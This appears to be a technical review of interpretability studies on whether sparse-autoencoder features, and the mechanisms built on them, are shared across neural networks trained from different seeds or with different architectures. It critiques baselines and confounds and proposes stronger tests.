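In an early test, *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers from different seeds, each with 512 ReLU neurons. They then trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on each model's neuron activations and matched every latent in the first model to the most strongly correlated latent in the second. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched neurons the same way.

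This fits the superposition view well. The SAEs took the neurons' own activities as input, so a rotation of the residual stream can't explain the gap. Each model had its own SAE, and the search used the same rule for latents and neurons.

But the two medians describe different populations. When Bricken and colleagues enlarged the dictionary from 512 to 4,096 latents, three more specific latents replaced the single one for base64 (a way of writing data as ordinary characters). If all three have partners in the other model, base64 counts three times towards the median. The latents also leave out any of the neurons' activity that the SAE fails to reconstruct. And the comparison doesn't include a second SAE trained on the same model, so we can't tell how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the SAEs. Bricken and colleagues say that features may match poorly because the dictionaries split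 them differently or because the models learned different features.

The median correlation of 0.46 for neurons has no random baseline subtracted, so it doesn't conflict with the 1–5% figure for GPT-2.

Bricken and colleagues also compared the latents' effects on the output, which in a one-layer model follow almost directly from the weights. Two latents for Arabic script had an activity correlation of 0.91, but their effects on the scores of all possible next tokens had a correlation of only 0.23. Two latents that respond to the abbreviation of a journal name in citations had an activity correlation of 0.98, but the correlation between their effects was negative. Both strongly raise the score of the full stop that comes next, and their effects on other tokens look like noise. Bricken and colleagues therefore multiplied each latent's activity by its effect on the token that followed. By this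 measure, latents with similar activities usually helped predict the same tokens, which supports matching latents by activity, at least in a model this small.

Some mixed neurons have no hidden features for an SAE to recover. Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent superposition by training models in which only one neuron was active at a time, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things. They explain this with a model that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model splits its prediction among three tokens on the other inputs, and its average error is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the error falls to ln 2, or 0.69.

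Now suppose a second model's neuron responds to A and C. The second model predicts just as well as the first, but the correlation between the two neurons is zero. No SAE can isolate A in either model, because the first neuron has the same activity for A and B, and the second has the same activity for A and C. The two models therefore hold different information. Finding mixed neurons without counterparts is not enough to show that neuron matching undercounts what models share.

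### Larger language models

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, compared latents in larger models. They trained SAEs with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after every block of Pythia-160M and of Mamba-130M. For each Pythia latent, they recorded the highest correlation, over a million tokens, with any latent in any layer of Mamba. They then searched for matches to the same Pythia latents in a Pythia model trained from another seed, and in a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia. The search in the second set gives the same-model baseline needed to interpret the other two. The table gives the average highest correlation for each search.

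| Setting | Same Pythia model, new SAEs | Another training run of Pythia | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.806 | 0.725 | 0.681 |
| Twice as many latents | 0.795 | 0.733 | 0.701 |
| TopK SAEs | 0.726 | 0.680 | 0.643 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.878 | 0.847 | 0.792 |

In the main experiment, retraining only the SAEs lowers the average from a perfect 1 to 0.806. Changing the model's seed as well lowers it by another 0.08. Retraining the SAEs alone therefore produces more than half as much disagreement as there is between the two Pythia models, and the same is true in the other rows. As a random baseline, Wang and colleagues used an SAE with random weights and the same number of active latents, and the average was below 0.2. These results are good evidence that language models trained from different seeds share many latents.

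The averages may still make the models look more alike than they are. The latents with correlations close to 1 mostly respond to single tokens. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each latent's complexity, and the more complex latents tended to have poorer matches. Even an untrained transformer carries each token's embedding in its residual stream, so SAEs could find single-token latents there too. Training an SAE on an untrained model would test for this, unlike using a random SAE on a trained model.

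Correlations can also understate agreement between complex latents. Two latents may respond to the same theme but activate most strongly on different examples. Wang and colleagues could not distinguish such pairs from features that really differed, so they could not identify any feature specific to one architecture.

The experiment gives only indirect evidence that latents agree better than neurons, because it compared neurons between Pythia and Mamba but not between the two Pythia seeds. Neurons averaged 0.291, against 0.078 for a random counterpart, and latents averaged 0.681, against just under 0.2. Subtracting these baselines leaves about 0.21 for neurons and 0.49 for latents. But Mamba has no exact equivalent of MLP neurons, and the latents came from the residual stream, which carries information about the current token that no single MLP neuron has to respond to. The difference therefore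 combines the effects of separating features and of examining another part of the model.

Latents that respond to the same inputs could still point in unrelated directions. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether matched latents are also arranged alike. Their procedure was:

1. Run two models on the same text, and pair each latent of one with the most strongly correlated latent of the other.
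2. Drop pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs whose five strongest tokens have no word in common.
3. Drop pairs in which several latents have the same partner.
4. Compare the decoder directions of the remaining latents, using scores that no rotation can change.
5. Compute the same scores after pairing the latents at random.

SVCCA discards minor directions and then measures how well linear combinations of the two sets of latents can match. RSA measures whether latents that are far apart in one model have partners that are far apart in the other. For a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs, while RSA was only 0.195, compared with 0.0004. SVCCA allows some directions to stretch more than others and RSA doesn't, so the matched latents seem to occupy related subspaces but not to be spaced in the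 same way.

Smaller groups of latents gave similar results. For 24 emotion-related latents in two Pythia models of different sizes, SVCCA was 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairs. Between Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, latents for countries scored 0.39 against 0.17, a difference that was not statistically significant.

These scores cover only the pairs that passed the filters, usually about 20% of them, and only 7% for two Llama models. Lan and colleagues built their baseline by shuffling partners among the remaining latents, so it shows that the pairing matters, but not that most latents have a counterpart. The pairing also relied on very little text, about 22,500 tokens for the Gemma models. A latent active on one token in 10,000 would be active on about two of these. If an unrelated latent were also active on two tokens, and one of them was the same, the correlation between the two latents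 would be about 0.5. Such pairs could pass the filter for shared words, though they would tend to lower the geometric scores.

In their main comparisons, Lan and colleagues use models that differ in size, version or training, and they don't include neurons. Their results support the premise that language models share features, but they don't test whether separating features raises agreement.

### Networks with known features

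Toy networks allow a direct test because researchers can check the latents against the true features. Longon and colleagues used the pairs of toy networks in which different seeds had packed 64 features differently. They trained a separate SAE with 64 latents on each network and calculated soft-matching scores on held-out data. In networks with 16 or 32 neurons, latents agreed much better than neurons did. At 32, where both networks represented nearly all the features, the score for latents came close to 1. In networks with 8 neurons, latents agreed less well than neurons did.

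Longon and colleagues suspect that the score fell at 8 neurons because the two networks had few features in common. If so, the lower score may be the more accurate one. Compressed sensing provides another possible explanation. Each feature was present 10% of the time, so about 6.4 of the 64 were active at once, and recovering them takes at least roughly 6.4 × ln 10, or about 15, neurons. Eight is well below this minimum, 16 is just above it, and 32 is far above it. The threshold is only approximate, and the smaller networks didn't represent all 64 features, but it matches the point where the score changes from falling to rising.

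A dictionary has more units than a layer of neurons, and fewer of them are active at once. These differences alone might raise the score. To control for this, Longon and colleagues also matched the latents of a random SAE on one network to those of a trained SAE on the other. This control can't rule out that two trained SAEs agree because SAE training pushes both towards the same kinds of latents. In the toy networks, however, they could compare both latents and neurons with the true features, and the latents corresponded better at every size.

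Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Representational Alignment of Neural Systems in Superposition*, did a similar experiment with 1,024 features, of which 32 or 64 were active at once. The minimum number of neurons is then about 111 or 177, respectively. With independent random packings, a linear map between two networks of 111 neurons would explain only about 11% of the variance, even though both store all 1,024 features.

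Liu and colleagues first trained SAEs with access to the true features. As long as the networks had more neurons than the minimum, the recovered features agreed almost perfectly. They then trained an SAE on each network separately, using only its neural activity, as one would have to with a real model. They measured how much of the variance in one network's latents a linear map from the other's latents could explain. Agreement was far higher than for the raw activities and approached the level reached with the true features. Below the minimum, agreement fell for the raw activities and for both kinds of SAE.

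This shows that SAEs can undo superposition without being given the features, but the conditions were ideal. The activities were exact linear sums of features drawn at random. The SAEs also had the correct number of latents and the correct number active at once, both of which are unknown for language models. Having the correct numbers made the SAEs less likely to split or merge features.

### Neurons and latents in image networks

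Longon and colleagues repeated their test on ResNet50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. For each architecture, they trained two networks on ImageNet from different seeds and put separate SAEs on a middle layer and a deep layer. They measured agreement with soft matching over 50,000 images. In ResNet50, replacing neurons with latents lowered agreement at the middle layer and raised it at the deep one. In the vision transformer, it raised agreement at both layers, more so at the deep one.

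The proposed explanation is that deeper layers represent more complex and rarer features, which are more likely to be in superposition. At the middle layer of ResNet50, the neurons may already be separate enough that the SAE's errors lower the score more than separating the features further raises it. This is plausible, since single neurons in early layers tend to match well between seeds. But the explanation came after the result, and it makes the superposition view compatible with either a rise or a fall in the score. A stronger test would first estimate how mixed each layer's neurons are and then predict where the score will rise.

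The vision transformer is weaker evidence that undoing superposition raises agreement. Longon and colleagues measured the outputs of its MLP layers rather than its neurons, so two networks may match poorly just because their axes differ. Latents matched by their activity don't have this problem, so the rise in agreement could come from removing the effect of rotation, from undoing superposition, or from both. The ResNet50 channels come just before a ReLU, which fixes their axes, so only the two ResNet50 layers bear directly on the argument about neurons. Agreement rose at one and fell at the other.

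Linear regression avoids the problem of rotation. Longon and colleagues used it to predict one network's neurons from either the neurons or the SAE latents of another. The latents generally predicted better, in both toy networks and image networks. Only the network used for prediction needs an SAE, because a linear map can recombine its separated features to match the other network's neurons.

When Longon and colleagues predicted one network's latents from the other's, however, the score was lower than for predicting neurons from neurons in every case except the toy networks with 32 neurons. If the SAEs had recovered the same features from both networks, the score would have been 1. They suggest that the errors of the two SAEs add up and that the larger dictionaries contain redundant latents. Another possible reason is that SAEs trained with different seeds learn many different latents even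 on the same network.

One-to-one matching and regression lead to different conclusions about whether SAEs make two networks look more alike. A neuron in one network often has no close match in the other, yet a combination of the other network's neurons predicts it well. SAEs therefore have more room to improve one-to-one matching than regression, so their errors matter more under regression. This weakens the claim that SAEs reveal hidden agreement in image networks, because a linear map could already capture much of what they add to one-to-one matches.

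Longon and colleagues also predicted brain activity in people looking at photographs. For one participant, replacing neurons with latents improved the prediction by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the vision transformer, and results for three other participants were similar. No SAE was applied to the brain data, so the agreement can't result from SAEs shaping both sides of the comparison. But the experiment shows only that latents are useful predictors, not that two networks share them.

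### Joint training of the SAEs

After testing models with known features, Liu and colleagues turned to DINO and CLIP, two families of vision encoders. They compared 630 pairs of layers in both directions, using the residual stream and, for CLIP, also the output of MLP layers. For each pair, they measured how well one model's raw activations linearly predicted the other's, and then how well the first model's latents did. In most cases the latents predicted better, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that trained networks arrange their features differently.

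There is a serious confound, because they trained the two SAEs jointly. The loss for models a and b was

Σ ‖yᵢ − Dᵢ·TopK(Eⱼyⱼ)‖², summed over all four choices of i and j from {a, b}

up to a constant factor. When i and j are the same, the SAE reconstructs a model's own activations, as usual. When i is b and j is a, the encoder for model a has to produce latents from which a linear map can reconstruct model b. That is nearly the same quantity as the final score, so training directly rewarded a higher result. The raw activations had no such training.

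The dictionaries also had twice as many dimensions as the activations. Because TopK is nonlinear, the extra latents let the encoder compute a wider range of functions, whereas a linear encoder's extra outputs would only be weighted sums of the original activations. The comparison is therefore between a linear prediction and a more flexible nonlinear one. Liu and colleagues calculated the scores on 10,000 images held out of training, which guards against overfitting but does not correct for this difference in flexibility.

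The extra flexibility could raise the score even without superposition. Suppose that network A has one neuron for each of two independent properties, x₁ and x₂, each present half the time, and network B has a neuron that responds only when both are present. The best linear prediction from A has a correlation of 0.82 with B's neuron. A nonlinear encoder trained to predict B can learn the latent ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 when both properties are present and 0 otherwise. The correlation then rises to 1, but only because the encoder computes a combination that network A didn't represent.

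Liu and colleagues also used SAE reconstructions of the second model's activations as the target. These are in superposition by construction, and the latents again predicted them better than raw activations did. This confirms that the theory applies where its assumptions hold, but the confound remains, because the reconstructions come from the same joint training, which rewards predicting the other model. Training each SAE on one model alone, as Longon and colleagues did, would remove that reward. One could then compare the latents with an equally wide set of random nonlinear features.

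Even without the confound, the results would provide little evidence about models that differ only in random seed, because DINO and CLIP have different training objectives. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only artificial vision encoders.

### A test on the GPT-2 seeds

Of these studies, only those by Bricken and colleagues and Wang and colleagues matched latents between language models trained from different seeds. Only Bricken and colleagues also matched the same models' neurons by the same rule, and their models had one layer. Their result makes it likely that matching neurons undercounts what those small models share, but the evidence for GPT-2 is indirect.

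A direct test could use the five GPT-2 models that Gurnee and colleagues compared:

1. Train two SAEs on the MLP neurons of each model, with different SAE seeds and the text in a different order.
2. On new text, find the best match for every neuron in the other models, and do the same for every latent.
3. Match the latents of the two SAEs trained on the same model, as a yardstick.
4. Repeat the search for latents with SAEs trained on untrained GPT-2 models, to find out how much agreement arises without learning.
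5. For each neuron that has no counterpart, measure how much of its variance the matched latents account for.

If the SAEs are trained on the activations of the MLP neurons, both counts describe the same activations, and rotation of the residual stream doesn't affect either one. Some of the SAEs should have only as many latents as there are neurons, because a larger dictionary might raise agreement by itself.

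The last step tests the undercount claim most directly. In the four-feature example, a₁ has no good match, but two matched latents, f₁ and f₂, account for all of its variance. If most unmatched neurons in GPT-2 were like a₁, and agreement was well above that of the untrained models, the neuron count would be missing shared features. If the matched latents accounted for little of the unmatched neurons' activity, even though SAEs trained on the same model agreed well with each other, the models would probably represent different things in those neurons.

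## Whether shared features amount to shared mechanisms

If an SAE latent in one model matches a latent in another, the two models probably represent much the same property. The match doesn't show how either model computes that property or uses it. Two networks can have similar activations or carry out the same steps without doing both.

### Addition on a circle

Rotating a transformer's residual stream and adjusting its weights to compensate leaves its mechanism unchanged, even if no coordinate of the new stream matches the original. Linear CKA would still show that the two streams agree. But networks can also implement the same algorithm when no linear map relates their activations.

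Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, much as a clock adds hours and starts again after 12. The networks usually place the numbers on circles. On each circle, the number a is at

(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59

and k is a whole number called the frequency. Suppose one network uses a frequency of 3, another uses 17, and both process their circles in the same way. Over all 59 numbers, the coordinates of one circle are uncorrelated with those of the other. Linear CKA between the circles is therefore 0, although the algorithm is the same.

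Zhong and colleagues also describe two different algorithms that start from the same circle. The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, multiplies the coordinates of the two inputs to add their angles:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

It does the same for the sine, then gives each possible answer c a score of cos w(a + b − c), which is highest for the correct answer. The Pizza algorithm adds the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The sum is

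2 cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The line this vector lies on depends on a + b, so it identifies the answer. But the vector's length depends on a − b, and the score for answer c is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c). If the inputs are opposite each other on the circle, the vector is zero. On a clock face, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both give the centre, although the answers are 8 and 10. A Pizza network needs several circles with different frequencies to handle such cases.

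One of Zhong and colleagues' networks had constant attention, which can't multiply its inputs. When they kept only one circle of its input features, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its output scores and the Clock formula explained 75%. In a network with ordinary attention, the correct answer's score depended much less on a − b than it did in the constant-attention network, as expected under the Clock algorithm. The two networks differ in architecture, so the comparison doesn't show that changing the random seed alone would change the algorithm.

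Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the algorithms differ at all. They analysed the same two trained networks, grouping the MLP neurons by frequency. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in a group's pre-activations, and the points formed the disc that the Pizza algorithm predicts. They explain this with a simple model of a neuron, in which the pre-activation is cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) for some angle φ. This equals

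cos φ · (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ · (sin wa + sin wb)

so every neuron in the group is a weighted sum of the two Pizza coordinates.

This is good evidence against the claim that the network with ordinary attention multiplies its inputs before the MLP. It is less clear whether the two networks share the whole algorithm, because the same disc of pre-activations doesn't by itself explain why their output scores depend so differently on a − b.

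The answer also depends on how much detail counts as part of the algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the Clock and Pizza networks as both using an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that a number's remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine its remainder after division by 15. In the networks, each group of neurons favours an evenly spaced set of answers, such as every fourth number, and several groups together single out one answer. At this level, the two networks do the same thing, despite what the paper calls their "low level differences".

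### Networks that combine permutations

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) compared mechanisms across seeds on a broader family of tasks by training networks on group composition. A group is a set of operations in which combining any two, or undoing any one, gives an operation in the set. For example, the group S₅ consists of the 120 ways to reorder five objects. Given two reorderings a and b, the network has to output the single reordering ab that has the same effect as both in succession.

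The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues propose uses representations, in the mathematical sense of the word. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining operations. The steps are:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. Give each possible answer c a score equal to the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace is highest when the product is the identity matrix, as it is when c = ab.

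For addition on a circle, ρ(a) is a rotation by the angle wa, and the trace is twice the Clock score.

Every group has a limited number of irreducible representations, which can't be broken down into smaller ones. Chughtai and colleagues treat these as the features a network can learn. They examined in detail one S₅ network with 128 hidden neurons. Seven neurons used the "sign" representation, which records whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps. Another 119 used the four-dimensional "standard" representation, and two were never active. Removing the standard representation of ab from the neurons' activity raised the prediction error from almost zero to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 expected from guessing.

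They then repeated the analysis for seven groups and two architectures, with four seeds each, and concluded that every network used a version of this algorithm. But the representations varied across 50 seeds on S₅. Most networks learned two, usually sign and standard, while others learned more or different ones. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that the networks follow common principles but differ in their specific features and circuits.

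If two networks use different irreducible representations, their neurons' pre-activations are uncorrelated over all pairs of inputs, as with circles of different frequencies. So matching their neurons or SAE latents would not reveal that the networks follow the same algorithm.

### The dispute over the algorithm

Later researchers agreed that the networks' weights concentrate on a few representations but disagreed about what the networks do with them. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same setup and found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except for the one-number matrices of the sign representation. They argue that the neurons test whether the answer belongs to certain sets called cosets. One coset, for example, contains every reordering that sends object 1 to position 5. A neuron receives one number from each input,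 and the two cancel out if the combined reordering is in the coset. Twenty-five such tests can identify any of the 120 answers.

Stander and colleagues point out that most of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. To test their own account, they made several changes to 128 trained networks, including replacing ReLU with the absolute value. If a neuron only needs to distinguish zero from other values, this replacement should reduce the error, because ReLU turns negative values into zero and the absolute value doesn't. The average error fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

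Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, consider both explanations incomplete. They made the same changes to a network that could not be working as the coset account describes, and the results went in the same direction. They conclude that such changes can provide strong evidence against an explanation but only weaker evidence for one.

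Wu and colleagues therefore used a stricter test. They turned each explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy without trying every input. If the explanation leaves out something important, the program can't guarantee much. Their own account, which combines representations with cosets, guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 S₅ networks. The coset account guaranteed nothing for any of them, though they acknowledge that their translation of it into a program may have been too pessimistic.

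They also found a likely reason why networks learn some representations more often than others. A complete circuit for the standard representation needs at least 25 neurons, while one for another four-dimensional representation, which networks learn much less often, needs 100. Which representations a network learns is therefore less arbitrary than it first seemed. But inspection showed that the circuits in almost half the networks differed from their account, for instance because some of the required neurons were missing. So networks with different seeds may differ in more than which representations they learn.

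In these small networks, researchers could see every weight and test every input, but they still needed several attempts to work out an algorithm from the features. This suggests that after matching features in language models, researchers would still have most of the work of finding the algorithms ahead of them.

### What would count as a shared mechanism

Suppose a researcher finds a direction d in model A that represents French text, and wants to know whether model B uses the same feature in the same way. A convincing test would go as follows:

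1. Fit a rotation R that turns B's activation vectors into A's, using one set of documents. The direction in B that corresponds to d is then Rᵀd.
2. On new documents, check that the activity along Rᵀd in B rises and falls with the activity along d in A.
3. Add d to A's activations, or remove the part of them that lies along d, and record how the output changes. Use this to predict the effect of doing the same with Rᵀd in B, then test the prediction.
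4. Find the earlier features that produce the French feature in A and the later ones that depend on it. Map these into B as well, and check whether removing the earlier ones weakens the French feature there and whether removing the French feature weakens the later ones.
5. Check that B's weights connect the mapped features in the same way.

The third step needs at least two controls. A random direction of the same length shows how much an arbitrary disturbance of that size changes the output, and a French direction found in B itself shows how large an effect is achievable. If the map between models is a general linear map instead of a rotation, testing it on an unrelated feature also helps, because a flexible map may carry over a broad difference between texts instead of the specific feature.

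The fourth step is necessary because networks with different algorithms can pass the first three. In both a Clock and a Pizza network, moving an input's point from the position for 5 to the position for 6 should raise the answer by 1, so distinguishing the two algorithms requires examining their intermediate steps.

Removing features within one model is not enough to show that two models share a mechanism either. Nandan and colleagues' ablations suggest that universal neurons matter to the models that contain them, but the ablations don't test whether matched neurons have the same effect in both models.

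### Moving SAEs between seeds

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* describes work by Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), who fitted affine maps between language models of different sizes and used them to transfer a small model's SAE to a larger model. Training a new SAE for the larger model took less compute when it started from the transferred one. But an SAE can be a useful starting point even if its features do different work in the two models.

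*Polymorphism Is Rotation*, by Jordan McCann, tested transfer between seeds without retraining. McCann also summarised the results in a forum post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, whose full title adds the qualification "up to an unknown random rotation". McCann is an independent researcher, and the claim has not been reviewed. It rests on a 104,000-parameter transformer that checks brackets and on nine seeds of Pythia-70m, whose residual stream has 512 dimensions.

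McCann trained an SAE on one seed's residual stream and applied it to the others. He measured explained variance, which is negative if a reconstruction is worse than always predicting the average activation. For Pythia, its mean over pairs of seeds ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across seven points in the network before any correction, and from 0.85 to 0.99 after he rotated each seed's activations to fit those of the first.

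The scores before rotation are good evidence that an SAE can't be moved from one seed to another without rotation. The scores after rotation are much weaker evidence of shared features, because they measure only how well the SAE reconstructs the rotated vectors. The SAE could score well even if different latents were active for the two models on the same text. In the bracket model, the SAE explained 0.94 to 0.98 of the variance in random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The rotated activations scored only slightly higher, at 0.976 to 0.990. Most of the recovery could therefore come from lining up the directions in which the activations vary most.

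Comparing individual latents is more informative. McCann applied the same SAE to two Pythia seeds and correlated each latent's activity across the two. The average correlation rose from 0.01–0.08 before rotation to 0.25–0.44 after it. Depending on the layer, 15–51% of latents had a correlation above 0.5 after rotation. This suggests that rotation reveals some shared features but leaves much of the latents' activity unmatched.

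McCann also argues that the rotations are indistinguishable from random ones. The distance of a rotation from the identity matrix satisfies

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

where d is now the number of dimensions. A random rotation has a trace close to zero, so with 512 dimensions its distance should be about √1024, or 32. The average in Pythia was 31.99, and the rotations' eigenvalues also had the distribution expected of random rotations. This supports the view that the axes of one seed are almost unrelated to those of another. But the best-fitting rotation between two networks with no features in common would look random too, so the result doesn't show that a rotation is all that separates the seeds.

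### The decoder similarities

McCann trained separate SAEs on the different seeds and compared their decoder directions without rotating them first. For Pythia, the average cosine between a latent and its closest match was 0.91–0.93, which is hard to reconcile with a random rotation between seeds. He interprets the high cosine as a sign that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated axes.

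But the decoder has to rebuild each seed's activations along that seed's own axes. If the seeds' residual streams differ by a random rotation, the decoder directions for shared features should differ by the same rotation. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between a direction and its randomly rotated copy typically has a magnitude of about 0.04. An SAE with eight times as many latents as dimensions would have 4,096 latents, and even the best match among that many unrelated directions would usually have a cosine below 0.2.

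The cosines may be high because the SAEs started from the same random weights and training changed many of their decoder directions only slightly. McCann used just 65,536 tokens of text to train and evaluate the Pythia SAEs, whereas Borobia and colleagues used 1.5 million and found almost no agreement between SAE seeds. If this explanation is right, the high cosines are not evidence about the models. One could test this by training the SAEs from different seeds and comparing their decoders before and after applying R. If McCann's account is correct, the cosines should be low before the rotation and high after it.

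### Moving interventions between seeds

McCann also transferred steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. He made each vector by averaging a model's activations on each of two contrasting sets of 20 sentences, such as positive and negative ones, and subtracting one average from the other. When he added the vectors to Pythia models trained from other random seeds, without rotating them, they changed the next-token probabilities 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the model they came from.

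He calls this "inverted" transfer, but he measured it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and so can't show whether an effect has reversed. A vector might change the output more in another seed simply because it pushes the activations in an unusual direction. Comparing it with random vectors of the same length would test this. The forum post lists better transfer after rotating the vectors as a prediction, so the Pythia results show only that transfer fails without this correction.

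In the bracket model, a vector for how deeply the brackets are nested had almost the same effect in other seeds as in the original at a large enough dose. But these seeds shared their input and output weights, which McCann had copied from one model and frozen. The output weights fixed the direction for nesting depth in advance, so this result is weak evidence about models trained independently.

McCann also tested whether corresponding components matter equally in different seeds of the bracket model. After aligning the seeds' weights, he used the effect of removing each of ten components in one seed to predict the effect of removing its counterpart in another. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.52–0.69, although the models' outputs were almost identical. The seeds may therefore distribute computation differently across their components. However, the weights still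 differed substantially after alignment, so some components may have been matched with the wrong counterparts.

### Comparing circuits

Circuits can vary a lot even within one model, which makes it harder to test for a shared mechanism by comparing whole circuits across models. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied this variation in five language models on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice questions, but did not compare seeds. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated every unit's importance and took the top 10% of units as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these example circuits.

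The task's circuit covered 88.6% of a typical example's circuit when the units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but only 3.9% when they were MLP neurons. These figures are medians for one method of estimating importance, and another method gave a similar contrast.

The larger units recur partly because they matter for almost every task. With the method that gave 88.6%, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Two models with similar circuits of this kind might therefore solve the task very differently. Neuron circuits were much more specific: removing a task's own circuit did far more damage than removing another's. But if few of a model's important neurons recur from one example to the next, finding few counterparts in another model is weak evidence that its mechanism differs.

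The circuit found also depends on the method used to find it. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either. For the same model and task, the two methods' circuits overlapped by an average of 0.23 for attention heads and MLP blocks and 0.16 for neurons. Circuits that a single method found for different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56 for heads and blocks.

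As with SAEs, a comparison between seeds therefore needs a baseline from within each model. One could split a task's examples in half, find a circuit from each half with the same method, and measure how much the two circuits overlap. If they overlap little, low overlap between seeds is weak evidence that the mechanisms differ. If they largely overlap, one can map the circuit's features into the other model and test whether the connections between them have the same effects.
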